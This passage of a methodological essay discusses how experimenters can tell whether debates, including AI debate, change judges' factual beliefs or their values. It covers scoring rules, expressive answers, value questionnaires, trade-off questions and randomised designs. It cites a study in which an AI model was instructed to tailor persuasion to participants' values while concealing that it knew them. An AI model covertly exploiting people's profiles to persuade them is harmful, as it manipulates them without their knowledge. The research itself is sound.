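| Report | Chance of prize if true | Chance of prize if false | Overall chance for a judge who believes 80% |
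|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The same holds for any belief. Write p for the judge's true probability and q for r/100. The overall chance of winning is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The judge controls only the last term, the squared gap between the report and the belief. This term is zero when q equals p and otherwise lowers the chance of winning.

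Older quadratic scoring rules paid varying amounts of money, which encouraged people who dislike risk to give cautious answers. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui introduced a version that instead varies the chance of winning a fixed prize, and showed that honest reporting is then best whatever a person's attitude to risk. But the rule does not remove distortion from a judge's own stake in the answer.

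The mathematics behind the rule is sound, but people do not always respond as it predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule with a question that had a known correct answer. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and asked them to report how likely red was. The students could win $8, and all of them read that an honest answer would give them the best chance of winning. Some also saw exactly how each possible report would affect their chances.

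Students who saw details of how their answers affected their chance of winning gave a false answer 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for those who did not. Their false answers were off by an average of about 17 percentage points. When the correct answer was not 50 percent, 54 percent of the false answers lay between the correct answer and 50, and 33 percent between the correct answer and the nearer end of the scale. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false answers to 32.5 percent and removed the pull towards the centre. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias.

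The table shows why people might do this. Someone who believes 80 but reports 70 lowers their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the claim is true and raises it by 15 if it is false. On average, they lose one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents with an $8 prize. One student explained that an answer of 50 guaranteed a 75 percent chance of winning regardless of the urn.

In a debate experiment, this bias makes changes in belief look like changes in values. In one version of the example, the judge's probability that crime will fall goes from 0.40 to 0.66, while the weight on less crime stays at 50. If the judge reports only two-thirds of the true distance from 50 percent, the reports will be about 0.43 and 0.61. Dividing the true products of probability and weight, 20 and 33, by the reported probabilities gives weights of about 46 and 54. The experimenter would conclude that the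 judge had come to care 18 percent more about crime.

Danz and colleagues found that the bias can change a study's conclusions. They repeated a well-known experiment on why men choose to compete in tournaments more often than women. When participants did not see the details of the payment rule, men were more overconfident than women, and this helped explain the difference in their choices, as in the original study. The gap disappeared when participants saw the details, and confidence no longer helped explain the difference in choices. A researcher with only the second set of data would have looked to tastes to explain it.

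Experimenters should tell judges that honest answers give them the best chance of the prize, and offer the formula on request. Only one of the 60 students who did not see the details asked for them. Experimenters should also include a few questions with known probabilities to reveal any pull towards 50 in the answers.

Payment also limits the choice of propositions. An experimenter can't pay a judge this week for correctly predicting next year's crime rate. They can pay for a correct belief about a published trial in another city, but that belief may matter little to a judge who thinks their own city is different. If the focal belief can't be scored yet, it is better to ask about it without payment than to leave it out.

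### Answers that express a side

People sometimes misreport their factual beliefs to show which side they are on. A judge who has come to dislike facial recognition might report a 90 percent chance of widespread wrongful stops while privately thinking it is 60. Researchers call this expressive responding, or cheerleading. It makes a change in the judge's values look like a change in the judge's factual beliefs.

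The main evidence comes from surveys in which Democrats and Republicans answer factual questions differently. Bullock and colleagues showed in 2015 that this gap shrinks when researchers pay for accuracy, and *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) cites their result as a reason to pay for answers. Also in 2015, Prior, Sood and Khanna found much the same for reports about the economy. Part of the apparent disagreement about facts was therefore not a difference in settled beliefs.

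Payment may also make people think harder, so these experiments do not show that all the unpaid answers were insincere. Tsakas notes that people may misreport even when paid if they want to protect their self-image or to appear truthful to an audience. If judges see the details of a scoring rule, its pull towards 50 percent will shrink the gap between two sides who were both answering sincerely, and this will look like a reduction in cheerleading.

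An experimenter can test for expressive answers by paying a random half of the judges for accurate answers. If the debate appears to change the beliefs of unpaid judges much more than those of paid judges, and the paid judges did not see the payment formula, some of the unpaid judges' change was probably expressive. The experimenter can also ask about a few relevant facts that neither debater mentioned and that don't follow from anything they said. If a judge's answers to these also move towards the winning side, the judge may be expressing support for that side, or may have sincerely adjusted their beliefs to fit their new values, which payment would not prevent.

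### Certainty as well as a best guess

Two judges may both say that the system has a 60 percent chance of cutting crime, one after reading several studies and the other on a hunch. Under expected utility, this difference doesn't affect their verdicts because only the probability counts. But certainty may affect people's actual attitudes. In *A certainty-weighted, belief-based model of political attitudes*, Li, Pasek and Krosnick (2025) extended the expectancy-value model so that a belief's influence depends on how certain the person is of it. They tested the model on Americans' attitudes to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

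If they are right, an experimenter who ignores certainty can mistake a change in certainty for a change in values. Suppose the facial recognition judge is unsure of the 40 percent estimate and gives it only three-quarters of its full influence. The prospect of less crime then contributes 0.75 × 0.4 × 50 = 15 points. After the debate confirms the estimate, the judge gives it full influence, and the contribution rises to 20 points. Someone who measured only the probability would calculate that the weight the judge places on less crime had risen from 37.5 to 50, when it had been 50 all along.

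Debates may well affect how certain people are of their beliefs. In the experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people, either trying to strengthen or weaken their views on subjects such as housing and immigration, or discussing something non-political. The political conversations consistently made people less confident in their beliefs.

For a quantity such as the number of wrongful stops, the experimenter can ask for a best guess and a range that the judge is 90 percent sure contains the answer. For a true-or-false claim, the probability the judge gives already expresses doubt, so the experimenter should also ask how firm that probability is, for example how much the judge would expect to change it after reading a good study.

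### Asking again after a delay

Answers given right after a debate may reflect arguments that the judge will soon forget. A second measurement a week or more later shows which changes last. It should repeat the question about the verdict as well as those about beliefs, because people can forget the evidence for a conclusion and keep the conclusion. Suppose the judge's probability that crime will fall drops from 0.66 back to 0.50, while the prospect of less crime still contributes 33 points. The implied weight then rises from 50 to 66. This would look like a delayed change in values, even though the judge had only forgotten the crime figures and remembered their verdict.

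If judges answer the same question before and after the debate, they may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which hides real changes. To avoid this, the experimenter can prepare several questions about the same issue and give each judge a different one each time, in random order. Group averages from before and after the debate are then comparable, but the experimenter can no longer calculate how much any one judge changed.

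### Beliefs and donations at debating tournaments

Schwardmann and colleagues used most of these methods at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021. The first two were held in Munich and Rotterdam, and the other two, organised by debating societies in Amsterdam and London, were held online. In all, 473 debaters from 58 countries completed 4,854 surveys about 19 motions.

The participants were debaters, not judges, so the study shows how arguing for a position affects the person arguing. The organisers announced each motion and randomly assigned debaters to a side. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then debated for about an hour. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the two sides' answers must have come from the side they were assigned.

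The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and again after it but before hearing who had won. The researchers measured three things. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, they were:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.
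- **Confidence.** They gave the probability that teams on the proposition side, which argues for the motion, would come first in at least half of the other debates on the same motion.
- **Charity allocations.** They divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement, as a measure of their values.

The binarized scoring rule determined the payments for the first two. The researchers scored every answer so that a higher number favoured the proposition. At the start of the tournament the two sides had almost identical factual beliefs. The gaps that then opened up between them were:

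| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.15 | 5.06 |
| Confidence (percentage points) | 5.92 | 7.94 (online only) |
| Charity allocations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.20 |

Fifteen minutes of preparation made debaters believe more of the facts that suited their side. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly reduce this effect, and none of the changes between the two surveys was statistically significant. The debaters had listened, since the average number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"* (2022) reports that the gap in factual beliefs was still 4.06 points on the second day of the online tournaments.

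The evidence that values changed is much weaker. Before the debate, the effect on donations was about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for factual beliefs. The donation question could detect differences, because debaters whose politics matched the proposition gave it 0.38 steps more than others did. But it was the last and most complicated question, and the researchers suspect that online participants rushed it. The donation gap before the debate was a statistically significant 0.28 steps at the in-person tournaments and roughly zero online. The donation gap after the debate was significant overall, but it fell to 0.15 steps and lost significance when the researchers excluded debaters who had guessed what the study was about. The gaps in factual beliefs remained significant with the same debaters excluded.

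The confidence measure is harder to classify. It is a probability that can be checked against the tournament results, but a debater could raise it after finding either better evidence or a more appealing moral argument. Similarly, asking judges which side other judges will favour would not show whether a debate had informed them.

Expressive answers could explain some of the gap in factual beliefs, since debaters may want to stay loyal to their side. At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros, and the larger prize made no clear difference. The gap was an estimated 0.6 points wider with the larger prize, but the margin of error was about 6 points either way, so a large reduction remains possible. There was also no unpaid group for comparison. The gap could also be larger than measured. The instructions explained the scoring rule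 with a formula and an example, which debaters at the online tournaments could open by clicking a box. If this explanation pulled answers towards 50 percent, as it did for the students in Pittsburgh, the true gap was larger than 7 points.

The adjudicators decided the debates, as the judge does in AI debate. At the online tournaments they also answered the factual questions, and their average of 54.6 was between the two sides' averages of 51.5 and 60.5. But they answered only before the debates, because a survey afterwards interfered with their deliberations about the scores and was difficult to run online. Asking them the same questions again afterwards, along with how they would divide the money, would have shown whether the debates changed their beliefs, their values or both.

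## Measuring values before and after a debate

Researchers can check the weights calculated from judges' reported probabilities by asking the judges about their values directly. Bardi and Goodwin's *The Dual Route to Value Change* defines a value change as a change in the rating or ranking a person gives a value on a questionnaire. This definition is convenient, but a judge may also change a rating after learning something or starting to use the rating scale differently. Some instruments rule out more of these explanations because they specify details that the judge would otherwise have to fill in.

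### What each instrument holds fixed

| Instrument | What it holds fixed | What else can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General value questionnaire | The list of values | Beliefs about threats, use of the scale |
| Agreement with an "ought" statement | The wording of the principle | Beliefs about its effects, a wish to justify the verdict |
| Importance rating | The outcome named | The amount the judge imagines, use of the scale |
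| Division of money or tokens | The total to divide | Beliefs about where the money would help |
| Best-worst choice | The alternatives | The amounts the judge imagines |
| Trade-off question | The outcomes, their amounts and their certainty | Doubts about the stated facts |

General questionnaires leave out the issue under debate. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how relevant considerations such as harm, fairness and loyalty are to right and wrong. In the Schwartz Value Survey, they rate 56 values, such as freedom and social order, on a 9-point scale. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues report in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* that results from over 200 samples in more than 70 countries fit a circular arrangement of these values. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, while ratings of values on opposite sides of the circle, such as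 wealth and helpfulness, tend to be unrelated or negatively correlated.

Factual beliefs can affect answers to value questions even when the questions don't mention the issue being debated. Bardi and Goodwin describe a comparison of matched groups of Finnish schoolchildren and students before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The later groups rated security as more important. They may have cared more about safety, or they may have cared the same amount but thought the world was more dangerous. A debater who cites a rise in stabbings could raise a judge's rating of security in either way.

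General questionnaires can also miss a change on a single issue. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) found that people divided points more equally between groups after thinking about a typical case of equality than after thinking about an unusual one. Changes in how they rated equality in the abstract did not explain the effect. Similarly, a debater might lead a judge who already values freedom to apply that value to police cameras for the first time, without changing the judge's rating of "freedom".

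The reliability of these scales varies. Bardi and Goodwin note that the Schwartz items on universalism (concern for all people and for nature) correlate fairly well with one another, while those on tradition correlate less. If a scale has a reliability of 0.6, people's scores on two occasions will correlate at only about 0.6 even if nobody's values have changed. A low correlation between tradition scores before and after a debate is therefore poor evidence that the debate changed anyone's attachment to tradition.

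"Ought" statements can be much closer to the issue, for example "the police ought not to scan people who are not suspected of anything". But people may choose their principles to suit their conclusions. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* sets out the value justification hypothesis, which holds that people on opposite sides of an issue appeal to different values to justify their attitudes. A judge persuaded by crime figures might start agreeing that "the state ought to put safety first" because it fits the new verdict. To detect this, the experimenter can ask a random half of the judges about their values before asking for the verdict, and the other half afterwards.

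When people divide a fixed total, they can't rate everything as important. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) describes two such tasks from health research. In one, patients divide 100 points among the five areas of life that matter most to them. In the other, they divide 12 tokens among areas of life, giving more to those most in need of improvement, so their answers depend partly on how bad they think things are. The charity task that Schwardmann and colleagues used at debating tournaments has a similar weakness, since a debater who came to think a charity ineffective might give it less without caring less about its cause. A later section describes a study that used token budgets with voters in the Philippines.

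In a best-worst task, people see several short lists of values and pick the most and least important in each. A value's score is how many times they pick it as most important minus how many times they pick it as least important. The task avoids rating scales, but it gives only the order of the values, and people still have to imagine how much of each value is at stake.

### A trade-off question for the facial recognition judge

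In a trade-off question, the experimenter states the outcomes and tells the judge to treat them as certain. The experimenter first puts numbers on the two outcomes in the example, such as 20 fewer serious assaults a year for "cutting violent crime" and 200 stops a year for "regular wrongful stops". The experimenter then describes two police plans that are identical except that the second prevents one more serious assault and leads officers to stop some number of additional innocent people for 20 minutes each.

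1. With 1 wrongful stop, the judge prefers the second plan. With 100, the judge prefers the first.
2. The experimenter narrows the gap. The judge accepts 5 stops but not 30, and then 8 but not 12.
3. At 10 stops the judge can't choose between the plans, so one assault is as bad as 10 wrongful stops.
4. Preventing 20 assaults is then worth as much as avoiding 20 × 10 = 200 stops, which is exactly the number at stake. The ratio of the weights, w1/w2, is 200/200 = 1.

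The first number a judge sees can influence the final answer, so the experimenter should start some judges with a high number and others with a low one. The calculation also assumes that 200 stops are 200 times as bad as one. A judge might forgive an occasional mistake but see 200 as a sign of oppressive policing. To check, the experimenter can ask how many stops the judge would accept to prevent all 20 assaults. If the answer is well below 200, the judge minds each stop more when there are many of them, and the experimenter should rely on questions about all 20 assaults.

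The ratio does not give the size of the weights, because 50 and 50 have the same ratio as 80 and 80. Combining it with the judge's probabilities and overall support does. If R is the ratio, then w1 = R × w2, and the formula for support becomes

w2 = Support / (p1 × R − p2)

Before the debate this is −10 / (0.4 × 1 − 0.6) = 50, so both weights are 50. But the result is sensitive to small errors. If the judge had answered 11 stops instead of 10, R would be 1.1, w2 would be 62.5 and w1 would be about 69. When the arguments for and against nearly balance, it is safer to report only the ratio, or to find w1 from a verdict under stipulated facts.

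### The standard gamble

The standard gamble measures the same ratio with a choice involving risk. Denœux explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern first derived the principle of maximum expected utility from axioms about preferences between lotteries. If a person follows that principle, the lotteries they accept reveal their utilities.

The judge can either keep things as they are or accept a gamble. With probability q, the gamble leads to 20 fewer assaults and no wrongful stops. Otherwise it leads to 200 wrongful stops and no fewer assaults. The experimenter varies q until the judge is indifferent. Keeping things as they are adds nothing to support and takes nothing away, so at that point

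q × w1 − (1 − q) × w2 = 0, which gives w1/w2 = (1 − q)/q

A judge with equal weights is indifferent when q is 50 percent. The earlier sections gave three accounts of how this judge's support could have risen from −10 to 10.5, and both methods can tell them apart:

| Account | Wrongful stops accepted per assault prevented | w1/w2 | q at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 10 | 1.0 | 50% |
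| After: only beliefs changed | 10 | 1.0 | 50% |
| After: only values changed | 22 | 2.2 | 31% |
| After: both changed | 13 | 1.3 | 43% |

The gamble gives the right ratio only if the judge has no separate dislike of taking chances. A judge who thinks one assault is as bad as 10 wrongful stops, but doesn't like gambling with public safety, might insist on a q of 60 percent. The experimenter would calculate a ratio of 0.67 and conclude that the judge minds the wrongful stops one and a half times as much as the assaults. If a debater then made the judge more cautious about new technology in general, q would rise again, and the rise would look like a further change in values.

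The trade-off question avoids this problem because the results of both plans are certain. The gamble is still worth adding because the real decision about facial recognition is also risky. If the judge's q changes while the number of stops per assault stays the same, the debate probably changed how cautious the judge is.

### Importance ratings and the range of outcomes

A weight in the formula should depend on how much is at stake. If the number of stops falls by nine-tenths and each stop is equally bad, the weight should fall by nine-tenths too. An experimenter could save time by asking the judge to rate, from 0 to 100, how important it is to avoid wrongful stops, but such ratings rarely change in proportion to the stakes.

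Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes and found that people adjusted their weights less than theory requires. Their index of range sensitivity is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they do not adjust at all. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that Von Nitzsch and Weber's results averaged 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared methods of measuring weights. According to Monat, direct importance ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. For swing weights, people judge the importance of going from the worst to the best outcome on offer.

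Monat shows the consequences with a choice of three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and scores each feature from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best. The cheapest car wins with 7 points, although it has the worst fuel economy and style and no advantage in performance. Fully adjusting for the $200 range would cut the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car would win.

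In a debate experiment, the same error can make a change in beliefs look like a change in values. Suppose a debater convinces the facial recognition judge that there would be only 20 wrongful stops a year, not 200. The true w2 falls from 50 to 5, and support rises from −10 to 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 5 = 17. If the judge still rates the importance of wrongful stops at 50, an experimenter who uses this rating as the weight will expect support to stay at −10 and may attribute the 27-point rise to a change in values. The trade-off answer would still be 10 stops per assault, which gives the correct ratio under the new facts, (20 × 10)/20 = 10.

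Some researchers think importance ratings measure something real because they tend to stay the same when the range changes. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, five of which found no sensitivity to range. Beattie and Baron suggested that people have "true" weights that don't depend on the context, perhaps for moral reasons. If so, an importance rating may be a fair measure of a judge's general concern about wrongful stops, and a change in it is worth reporting. The rating still can't serve as w2, the weight on a particular number of stops.

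### Answers made up on the spot and refusals to trade

Few people have considered how many wrongful stops they would accept to prevent an assault, so many judges will invent an answer when asked, and invented answers are easy to influence. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly altered participants' answers to political questions and then asked them to check the answers. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again, including a week later, their attitudes had shifted, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for the false answers.

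The experiment concerned political attitudes, but values may be no more stable. A judge who has just announced a verdict may infer from it how much they care about crime. The experimenter can ask several trade-off questions about different crimes and police intrusions to see whether the answers are consistent. A comparison group that answers twice without hearing a debate shows how much the answers change on their own.

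Some judges will refuse to name any number because they regard freedom from arbitrary stops as a right that no benefit can outweigh. Psychologists call such commitments sacred values. Leaving out the judges who refuse can reverse a result. Suppose five judges would accept 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 stops before a debate, an average of 15.4. After the debate, the first two refuse to accept any and the others don't change their answers. The average of the remaining three is 23.3, so the judges appear more tolerant of wrongful stops even though two of them have become less tolerant. Counting a refusal as zero stops gives an average of 14. The experimenter should also report the number of refusals and ask why each judge refused. Monat notes that people find trade-offs difficult even in ordinary decisions, so some judges who won't answer may be unable to decide rather than opposed to any trade-off.

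### Changed use of the scale

Health researchers often ask patients to rate their condition before and after treatment, and have found that the meaning of the ratings can change in between, which they call response shift. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain as 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decided that the 8 should have been a 6, so his pain had improved by one point on his new scale rather than three.

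Sawatzky and colleagues distinguish three forms of response shift. *Recalibration* is a change in a person's internal standards, as with this patient. *Reprioritisation* is a change in how important different parts of life are to the person, and *reconceptualisation* is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. Health researchers have to allow for all three to tell whether a treatment worked. In a debate experiment, however, reprioritisation may be the change in values the experimenter is looking for, in which case only the other two are errors.

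Recalibration could easily happen in a debate. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 interview-based and mixed-method studies, links it partly to patients comparing themselves with people in poorer health. Suppose the facial recognition judge rates a 20-minute wrongful stop as 8 out of 10 for badness, and then hears about a man jailed for a month after a false match. The judge may reserve 10 for cases like his and rate the stop as 5, while minding it as much as before. The number of stops the judge would accept to prevent an assault need not change, because it doesn't depend on how the judge uses the 10-point scale.

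The usual remedy for ratings is the *then-test*, in which people rate their earlier state again after the treatment. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces it to 1979 work by Howard and colleagues on a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they said the course had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the course had changed participants' idea of what counted as dogmatic, and proposed comparing the final ratings with new ratings of how dogmatic participants had been at the start. After a debate, a judge could likewise rate again how bad a wrongful stop had seemed beforehand. But this relies on memory, and people can misremember their own opinions, as did the participants who accepted altered answers as their own.

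Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies of response shift. Of these, 130 detected it, but it appeared in only 16 percent of the 4,868 individual effects tested. Median recalibration effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. Effects of that size are large enough to matter, since one of the more successful attempts to change people's values moved their ratings by about half a standard deviation.

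### Experiments that changed measured values

In 1966, the psychologist Milton Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State University began a series of experiments that tried to make people dissatisfied with their own values. McLellan (1974) describes the main procedure in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*. Students ranked 18 values and guessed how their fellow students had ranked them. The experimenter then showed them the actual average rankings, with freedom first and equality eleventh, and remarked that students seemed much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's. A second table showed that students active in the civil rights movement ranked equality above freedom, while opponents of the movement ranked it low. The students compared both tables with their own rankings. Rokeach expected students who had ranked equality low to feel uncomfortable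 if they thought of themselves as fair-minded.

The researchers tested the students again after 3 weeks, 3 to 5 months and 15 to 17 months. Students who had gone through the procedure generally ranked freedom and equality higher than before, while a control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, their racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian than the control group's. The researchers observed behaviour for up to 21 months and found these students more likely to do things such as join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

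McLellan tested which parts of the procedure mattered, using 300 students and a test four weeks later. Versions that left out either the other students' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation produced no significant change in either value. McLellan took this as evidence that suggestion alone does not easily make values appear to change. But the interpretation also presented equality as freedom for other people, so some students may have ranked equality higher because they now understood the word differently. The later behaviour is better evidence of changed values, because understanding a word differently on a questionnaire would not by itself lead someone to join a civil rights organisation.

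Maio and colleagues tested whether changing some values also changes related ones. They analysed data from 166 students at Cardiff University, who ranked 16 values and then saw invented average rankings, attributed to other students, that put one group of values first. The students read a flattering description of people with those values and explained in writing why their peers might hold them. They then ranked 16 values that were not in the first list. When the invented averages favoured loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace, the students moved related values, such as honesty and social justice, up by an average of 2.3 places relative to the first ranking. Opposing values, such as wealth and authority, fell by 2.6 places. The other three experimental groups showed the same pattern with other values.

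In any ranking, some values must fall when others rise, but here it was mostly the opposing values that fell. The unrelated values moved no more than they did in the control group, which makes it unlikely that the students were copying the list they had seen. However, they ranked the second set in the same session, so the experiment does not show whether the change lasted.

People can also change their values without hearing any message. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that most people hold many of the same values and rarely question them, so they have few arguments for them. In three experiments, analysing their reasons for a value led people to change their rating of it, unless the researchers had given them supporting arguments. Asking judges to explain their values before a debate may therefore change the values being measured. It is better to ask separate participants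 these questions in a pilot study.

The same idea suggests that a debater could weaken a judge's values by attacking them directly, and that an opponent could prevent this. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that a message against equality persuaded people less if they had first worked out a defence of equality.

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change values. Seven of them did not measure values beforehand. One of the best tests of duration was by Arieli and colleagues, who spent 30 minutes encouraging people to care more about others, partly by having them write an essay on the importance of kindness. The importance participants gave to such values rose by 0.53 standard deviations, and in a further experiment the effect was 0.43 after four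 weeks. Only one other experiment in the review had a later follow-up, after three months.

Bardi and Goodwin expect most changes after a single event to be temporary, because people soon return to their usual ways of thinking unless something repeatedly challenges those ways. They also expect people to resist direct persuasion more on values than on attitudes. An hour's debate on one policy therefore seems less likely to change a judge's general values than to change the judge's beliefs about that policy.

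These experiments suggest how to check whether a debate has changed the facial recognition judge's values. If the number of wrongful stops the judge would accept to prevent an assault rises from 10 to 22 because their values changed, they should also accept more bag searches to prevent the same assault, but give the same answers as before to unrelated trade-offs, such as between housing and parkland. The new answers should still hold a month later. If only the facial recognition answer changes, the judge may have changed their mind about something specific to the technology, such as how humiliating it is to be stopped because of a computer's mistake. The experimenter should ask about that before recording a change in values.

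## Randomising the information, the value appeals and the facts

Asking judges about their beliefs and values before and after a debate doesn't show which part of the debate caused a change, and it relies on judges answering accurately. An experimenter can learn more by controlling what the judges hear, for example by letting some debaters use only facts, or by asking some judges to base their verdicts on facts that the experimenter supplies. If the experimenter assigns judges to these versions at random, the groups are alike on average in every other way, so a difference between their verdicts can be attributed to what the experimenter varied.

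*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends a method of this kind, called implicit-mediation analysis. A mediator is a variable through which a treatment may affect an outcome. For example, a debate may change a verdict by changing a belief. Researchers usually measure mediators and estimate their role statistically, which requires assumptions examined in a later section. In implicit-mediation analysis, they instead compare versions of the treatment that contain different ingredients.

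### Four versions of the same debate

The simplest design for a debate has four groups of judges, or arms. The debater who supports facial recognition uses only facts in one arm, only value appeals in another and both in a third. In the fourth, the debater talks for the same length of time about something unrelated. The opponent reads the same script in every arm, because an opponent who could reply freely would answer facts with facts, and the arms would then differ in what both speakers said.

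Suppose the facts raise the judges' probability that the system will cut crime (p1) from 0.4 to 0.6, and the value appeals raise the weight they give to less crime (w1) from 50 to 70. The prospect of wrongful stops subtracts 30 points in every condition.

| Arm | p1 | w1 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 50 | −10 |
| Facts only | 0.6 | 50 | 0 |
| Value appeals only | 0.4 | 70 | −2 |
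| Both | 0.6 | 70 | 12 |

Compared with the "neither" arm, facts alone add 10 points, value appeals alone add 8, and the two together add 22. The combination adds 4 points more than the sum of the separate effects because the formula multiplies beliefs by values. With this interaction, facts add 14 points when the judges also hear the value appeals, and value appeals add 12 when the judges also hear the facts.

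Interactions are hard to measure precisely. With equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect of facts. Here the average effect is 12 points and the interaction is 4 points, so the experimenter would need 36 times as many judges to measure the interaction with the same relative precision.

The four arms show the effects of different kinds of content, but the kind of content does not determine whether it persuades by changing beliefs or by changing values, since vivid stories can change beliefs and statistics can change values. Judges may also suspect that a debater who offers no figures has no good ones.

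Suppose the value appeals also raise p1 slightly, from 0.4 to 0.45. Support in the "value appeals only" arm is then 0.45 × 70 − 30 = 1.5, and the appeals appear to add 11.5 points. An experimenter who attributed all 11.5 points to changed values would be wrong, because support would have risen by 3.5 points less if the judges' beliefs had stayed the same.

The remedy is to measure both routes in every arm. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a depression trial in which researchers varied parts of a therapy separately and measured the process each part was supposed to change, such as rumination. In a debate experiment, the facts should change the judges' probability estimates but not the number of wrongful stops they would accept to prevent an assault, and the value appeals should do the reverse. The experimenter should ask about both after the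 verdict. Judges may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021) discuss this problem in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, along with ways to measure how far people update their beliefs.

### Tailoring a message to someone's values

An experiment on election fraud beliefs shows why the label on a message is weak evidence of how it works. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In the first of two experiments, an AI model argued with some participants about the specific claim each had made. With others, it also had a summary of the participant's values and instructions to tailor its arguments to those values without revealing that it knew them. A comparison group got only a simple AI statement that the claim was wrong.

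The main outcome was participants' rating, from 0 to 100, of how likely it was that fraud had changed the result. Compared with the simple statement, the information-tailored conversation lowered this rating by 3.7 points and the values-tailored one by 2.4. The difference of 1.3 points was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two versions worked equally well. The standard error of the difference was also 1.3 points, so the information-tailored version could plausibly have been almost 4 points more effective or about 1 point less effective.

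Even a clear difference would not have shown that one version worked through values. Hopkins and colleagues' published instructions did not forbid the values-tailored AI from using facts, and both it and the information-tailored AI had instructions to persuade participants through the participants' own reasoning. The outcome was also a factual belief, so a participant who came to care more about fair elections but still thought that fraud had decided this one would have given the same answer as before. Appeals to fairness might have made some participants more willing to consider the evidence, but would then have worked by changing a belief.

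To find out whether the conversations changed values, the researchers would have needed an outcome that depends on values, such as support for ending postal voting. They could then have asked how many eligible voters participants would be willing to turn away to prevent one fraudulent vote. It would also help to vary the components of the conversation, as *Just the facts* did with eight versions of a similar dialogue. The second experiment by Hopkins and colleagues does offer a good model for the "neither" arm. Its control group argued with the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions, which gave participants a similar experience of conversation and persuasion without any content about the issue.

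### Verdicts on stipulated facts

An experimenter can also fix the facts for some of the judges instead of restricting the debater. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) describe this design in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*. Every participant receives either the treatment or no treatment. Some form their own view of the mediator, while others receive information that fixes it at a chosen value. If the treatment has less effect on those given the information, the mediator helps to explain the effect.

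In one of their examples, participants rated invented nominees to the US Supreme Court, and about half of the participants saw each nominee's party. Among Democrats who did not see the party, black nominees got more support than white ones. Fixing the party reduced this difference, which suggests that Democrats had supported black nominees partly because they assumed the nominees were Democrats too.

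In a debate experiment, all judges would learn about the policy, and a random half would hear the debate. Within each half, some judges would then give a verdict on their own view of the facts, while others would give one on stipulated facts, which they take as given. Suppose the judges state their support for facial recognition as a percentage, with 50 as neutral, and the averages are:

| Basis of the verdict | No debate | Debate | Effect of the debate |
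|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' own view of the facts | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Stipulated facts | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The 5-point effect that remains is the *controlled direct effect*, the effect of the debate when the stipulated facts are the same for everyone. Acharya and colleagues call the other 15 points the *eliminated effect*. It does not follow that the debate persuaded judges by 15 points through information, or that it persuaded them by 5 points through values.

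The remaining 5 points may reflect changed values. They may also come from a shift in attention, a wish to please the experimenter or a changed belief about something the experimenter did not stipulate.

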